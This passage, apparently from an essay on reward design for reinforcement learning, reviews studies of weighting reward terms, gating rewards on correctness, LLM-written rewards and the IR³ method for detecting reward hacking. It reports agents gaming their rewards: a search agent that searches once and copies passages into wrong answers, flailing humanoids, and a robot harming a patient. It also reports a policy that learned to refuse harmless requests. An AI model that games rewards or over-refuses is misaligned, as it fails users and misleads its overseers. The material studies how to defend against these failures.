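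Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then tested the score on a harder job. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and picked the better landing in pairs of video clips. All the participants saw 15 of these pairs, along with the total reward that their current weights gave to each clip. Six of them also saw the agreement score, which, if there are no ties, is

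(pairs ranked as the expert ranks them − pairs ranked the other way) / (all pairs)

Weights that agree with the expert on 12 of the 15 pairs score 0.6.

The researchers trained agents on each participant's final weights. The agents landed on the pad in 63% of tests on average when participants had the score, compared with 20% when they didn't (p = 0.042). The standard error in the group without the score was also 20 points. With five people in the group, that means one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four hardly ever did. Participants with the score did only slightly less work, adjusting the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

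These participants also started with knowledge that designers often lack. The researchers gave them the eight features and assumed these were enough to describe a good landing. The experiment therefore measures how hard it is to choose weights for known features, without the added difficulty of finding features that nobody has thought of.

### A task that needs less tuning

Simulated arm movements give a more hopeful result. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained more than 500 policies to control a muscle-driven model of the human arm. The policies learned to point at targets, track them or press the right button, with the reward

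r = w_b · (1 if the goal is reached) − w_d · (function of the distance) − w_e · (effort)

The researchers varied the three weights and the form of the terms. The distance term was essential for guiding the arm, and the bonus ensured it completed the task. The effort term was optional, and they advise leaving it out unless the movement becomes unstable, for example if the arm trembles. They turned these results into guidelines for people with no expertise in reinforcement learning and validated the guidelines on two further tasks, typing on a keyboard and operating a remote control. For this family of tasks, general guidelines can replace much of the trial and error.

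Selder and colleagues' tasks suit this kind of reward design unusually well. The distance from finger to button is a nearly perfect measure of progress, and the simulator registers the press. The designer still has to know that the goal is to press the button, not just to get close to it. One version of the distance penalty is (1 − e^(−10d)) / 10 per step. With d in metres, moving the finger from 50 cm away to 1 cm away removes about 90% of the penalty, so without a bonus the policy gains little more by pressing the button. Selder and colleagues illustrate this as one of the typical failures, in which the finger moves towards the button but doesn't press it. They also limit their conclusions to basic movement tasks, and expect tasks with ambiguous goals or many creative strategies to need other methods.

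### Good habits and wrong answers

An agent that answers questions has no such distance to measure. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a language model to answer questions with a search tool. When the reward depended only on the answer, the model often answered from memory or ignored what it had found. Verma therefore added points for good habits:

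r = F1 + w_g · grounding − w_c · cost − w_r · redundancy − w_a · invalid actions

F1 measures the word overlap between the answer and the correct one. Grounding compares the answer's words with the passages the agent retrieved. The other three terms penalise the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed commands.

The agent answered an average of 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right at training step 500, but only 19.9% at step 1,000, although the training reward had reached about 0.50 and grounding was about 88%. Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, but the figures show it by step 1,000. At step 1,302, the responses became extremely long and training collapsed. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again by step 1,416, which suggests that the limit was not the cause.

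In the log, the agent was making only about one query at step 1,000. This suggests that it had learned to exploit the reward by searching too little, whereas Verma says it had learned to look busy by searching a lot. A single search keeps the search penalty low, and an answer copied from the first passage counts as well grounded even if it's wrong. But some questions need two or three searches, and in an earlier experiment, allowing the agent four turns raised accuracy on them by about 15 percentage points. If this reading is right, the reward didn't account for the fact that the right number of searches depends on the question.

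Verma argues that changing the weights would only move the exploit, because each term pays out whether or not the answer is right. This is an argument from the form of the sum, and a reward with two terms shows when it holds. Let the reward be c + w · b, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and b is the number of points for good habits. Suppose the agent can choose among three strategies, with these invented results:

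| Strategy | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, hard questions | Points for habits (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 31% | 0% | 0 |
| One quick search | 20% | 1% | 0.9 |
| Thorough search | 30% | 2% | 0.2 |

The designer wants the thorough search, because memory will fail on facts that the model never learned. On ordinary questions, the thorough search earns more than memory if the weight w is above 0.05, and more than the quick search if w is below 0.14. Setting w to 0.1 would therefore be enough if all the questions were ordinary. On hard questions, however, the quick search earns the most whenever w is above 0.014. Any weight large enough to discourage guessing from memory on ordinary questions thus leaves the exploit in place on hard ones, as expected from Verma's argument.

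Verma's repair is to pay the points for habits only when the answer is correct. Verma uses a smooth gate for this, but a plain product shows the idea:

r′ = c · (1 + w · b)

With w = 0.5, the thorough search earns the highest average reward on both ordinary and hard questions. On ordinary questions it earns 0.33, against 0.31 for memory and 0.29 for the quick search. On hard questions it earns 0.022, against 0.0145 for the quick search. Every correct answer earns between 1 and 1 + w, so a strategy that is right more than 1 + w times as often as another always earns more, whereas no ratio guarantees this for the sum.

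The gate works like the vetoes in rubric rewards, and it needs a reliable test of correctness. Verma had a correct answer for every training question. A designer who trains a model to write essays or give advice has no comparable reference to check responses against. Like a veto, a strict gate also gives no guidance on a hard question if every response fails. Partial credit from F1 reduces this problem, but it also lets through some of the gated reward for answers that are partly wrong.

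### Rewards written by a language model

Several research groups have used language models to design rewards. The model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several candidate rewards as short programs. The system trains a policy on each, and the model then revises the most successful reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six of these methods on simulated robots. In one round of one method, a model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, and the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%. The model could propose plausible rewards, but the method still needed a measure of success to choose among them.

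Later rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards were weighted sums, and the revisions mainly changed the weights rather than the structure. They also tested 30 variations on the procedure, such as showing the model a longer history of its attempts, and only four clearly helped.

Two of the researchers then rated videos of the trained policies. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed when they were supposed to walk or crawl. In another set of tasks, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. A task description typically names the goal but omits requirements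 that any carer would take for granted, such as not hurting the patient.

Some methods replace the measure of success with a model that watches the policy on video, but video doesn't show force. Human raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks with patients. Two raters are too few to measure how common such failures are, but one robot that hurts its patient is enough to show that the score was missing something. *A Bird's-Eye View* therefore recommends giving a video judge the quantities that matter, such as speed or force, which requires someone to know what those quantities are.

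### Inferring what the policy exploits

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the trained policy instead of the task. It infers what training rewarded, identifies the features behind known exploits, and retrains the policy with those features removed or penalised.

1. For each prompt, sample one response y₊ from the trained policy and four from the model it started from. Train a network R to pick out the trained policy's response, by minimising −log( exp( R(y₊) ) / sum of exp( R(y) ) over all five ).
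2. Use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, to split R into separate contributions from each feature.
3. Average each feature's contribution over a set of labelled examples of reward hacking. Flag the feature if this average is positive and more than two standard deviations above the feature's usual mean.
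4. Add up the flagged contributions as R_hack and the others as R_clean, and retrain the policy on r′ = R_clean − η · R_hack, where η sets the size of the penalty.

The first step relies on the exact solution for KL-penalised training. The best possible R is log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) plus a constant for each prompt. If the policy has reached its optimum, this log ratio equals the original reward divided by β, up to a constant for each prompt. The method therefore needs only responses from the two models, not the reward model itself. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed reward had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real one.

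The table compares repaired policies with other defences. The gold reward and the gap between proxy and gold come from a synthetic test like the one by Gao's team. The refusal results come from a separate test in which the policy had learned to refuse harmless requests.

| Training | Gold reward | Proxy minus gold | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
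| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% |
| IR³, flagged features removed | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| IR³, flagged features penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

With the penalty, the policy also refused slightly more of the harmful requests, 91.2% compared with 89.8% before the repair. In a third test, of length bias, it won 67.2% of comparisons between responses of equal length. These are large gains, but IR³ used labelled examples of hacking, which a KL penalty doesn't. A penalty based on a simple classifier trained on the same examples would be a closer comparison. The results also cover only one strength of KL penalty.

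The designer supplies most of the task knowledge through the labelled examples. These already indicate the signature of each exploit, although Beigi and colleagues write that the method finds it without being told what to look for. A set of 100 to 500 examples can be enough, but the researchers acknowledge that collecting them requires some idea of what hacking looks like in the domain, so the method is less useful against exploits that nobody has anticipated. It also runs only after a policy has learned the exploit.

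The method can also miss a known exploit if the exploit is common. Suppose a feature is either on or off, and it is on in every labelled example and in a share p of ordinary responses. Its average contribution to the labelled examples is then √((1 − p) / p) standard deviations above its usual mean, which exceeds the threshold of 2 only if p is below 20%. If the ordinary responses include the trained policy's own, and a third of them are padded, the method would not flag padding. A designer could lower the threshold, but that might flag more harmless features.

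In return, the designer gets a list of suspect features to inspect. For length bias, IR³ flagged 22 features, which another language model summarised as wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. The designer still has to decide whether such a feature is ever useful. Suppose a complete proof gets 3 points from clean features and 1.5 from a flagged feature that responds to length, while a short, incomplete proof gets 2 and 0. The complete proof leads by 3 to 2 if the flagged feature is removed, but trails by 1.5 to 2 if the feature is penalised with η = 1.
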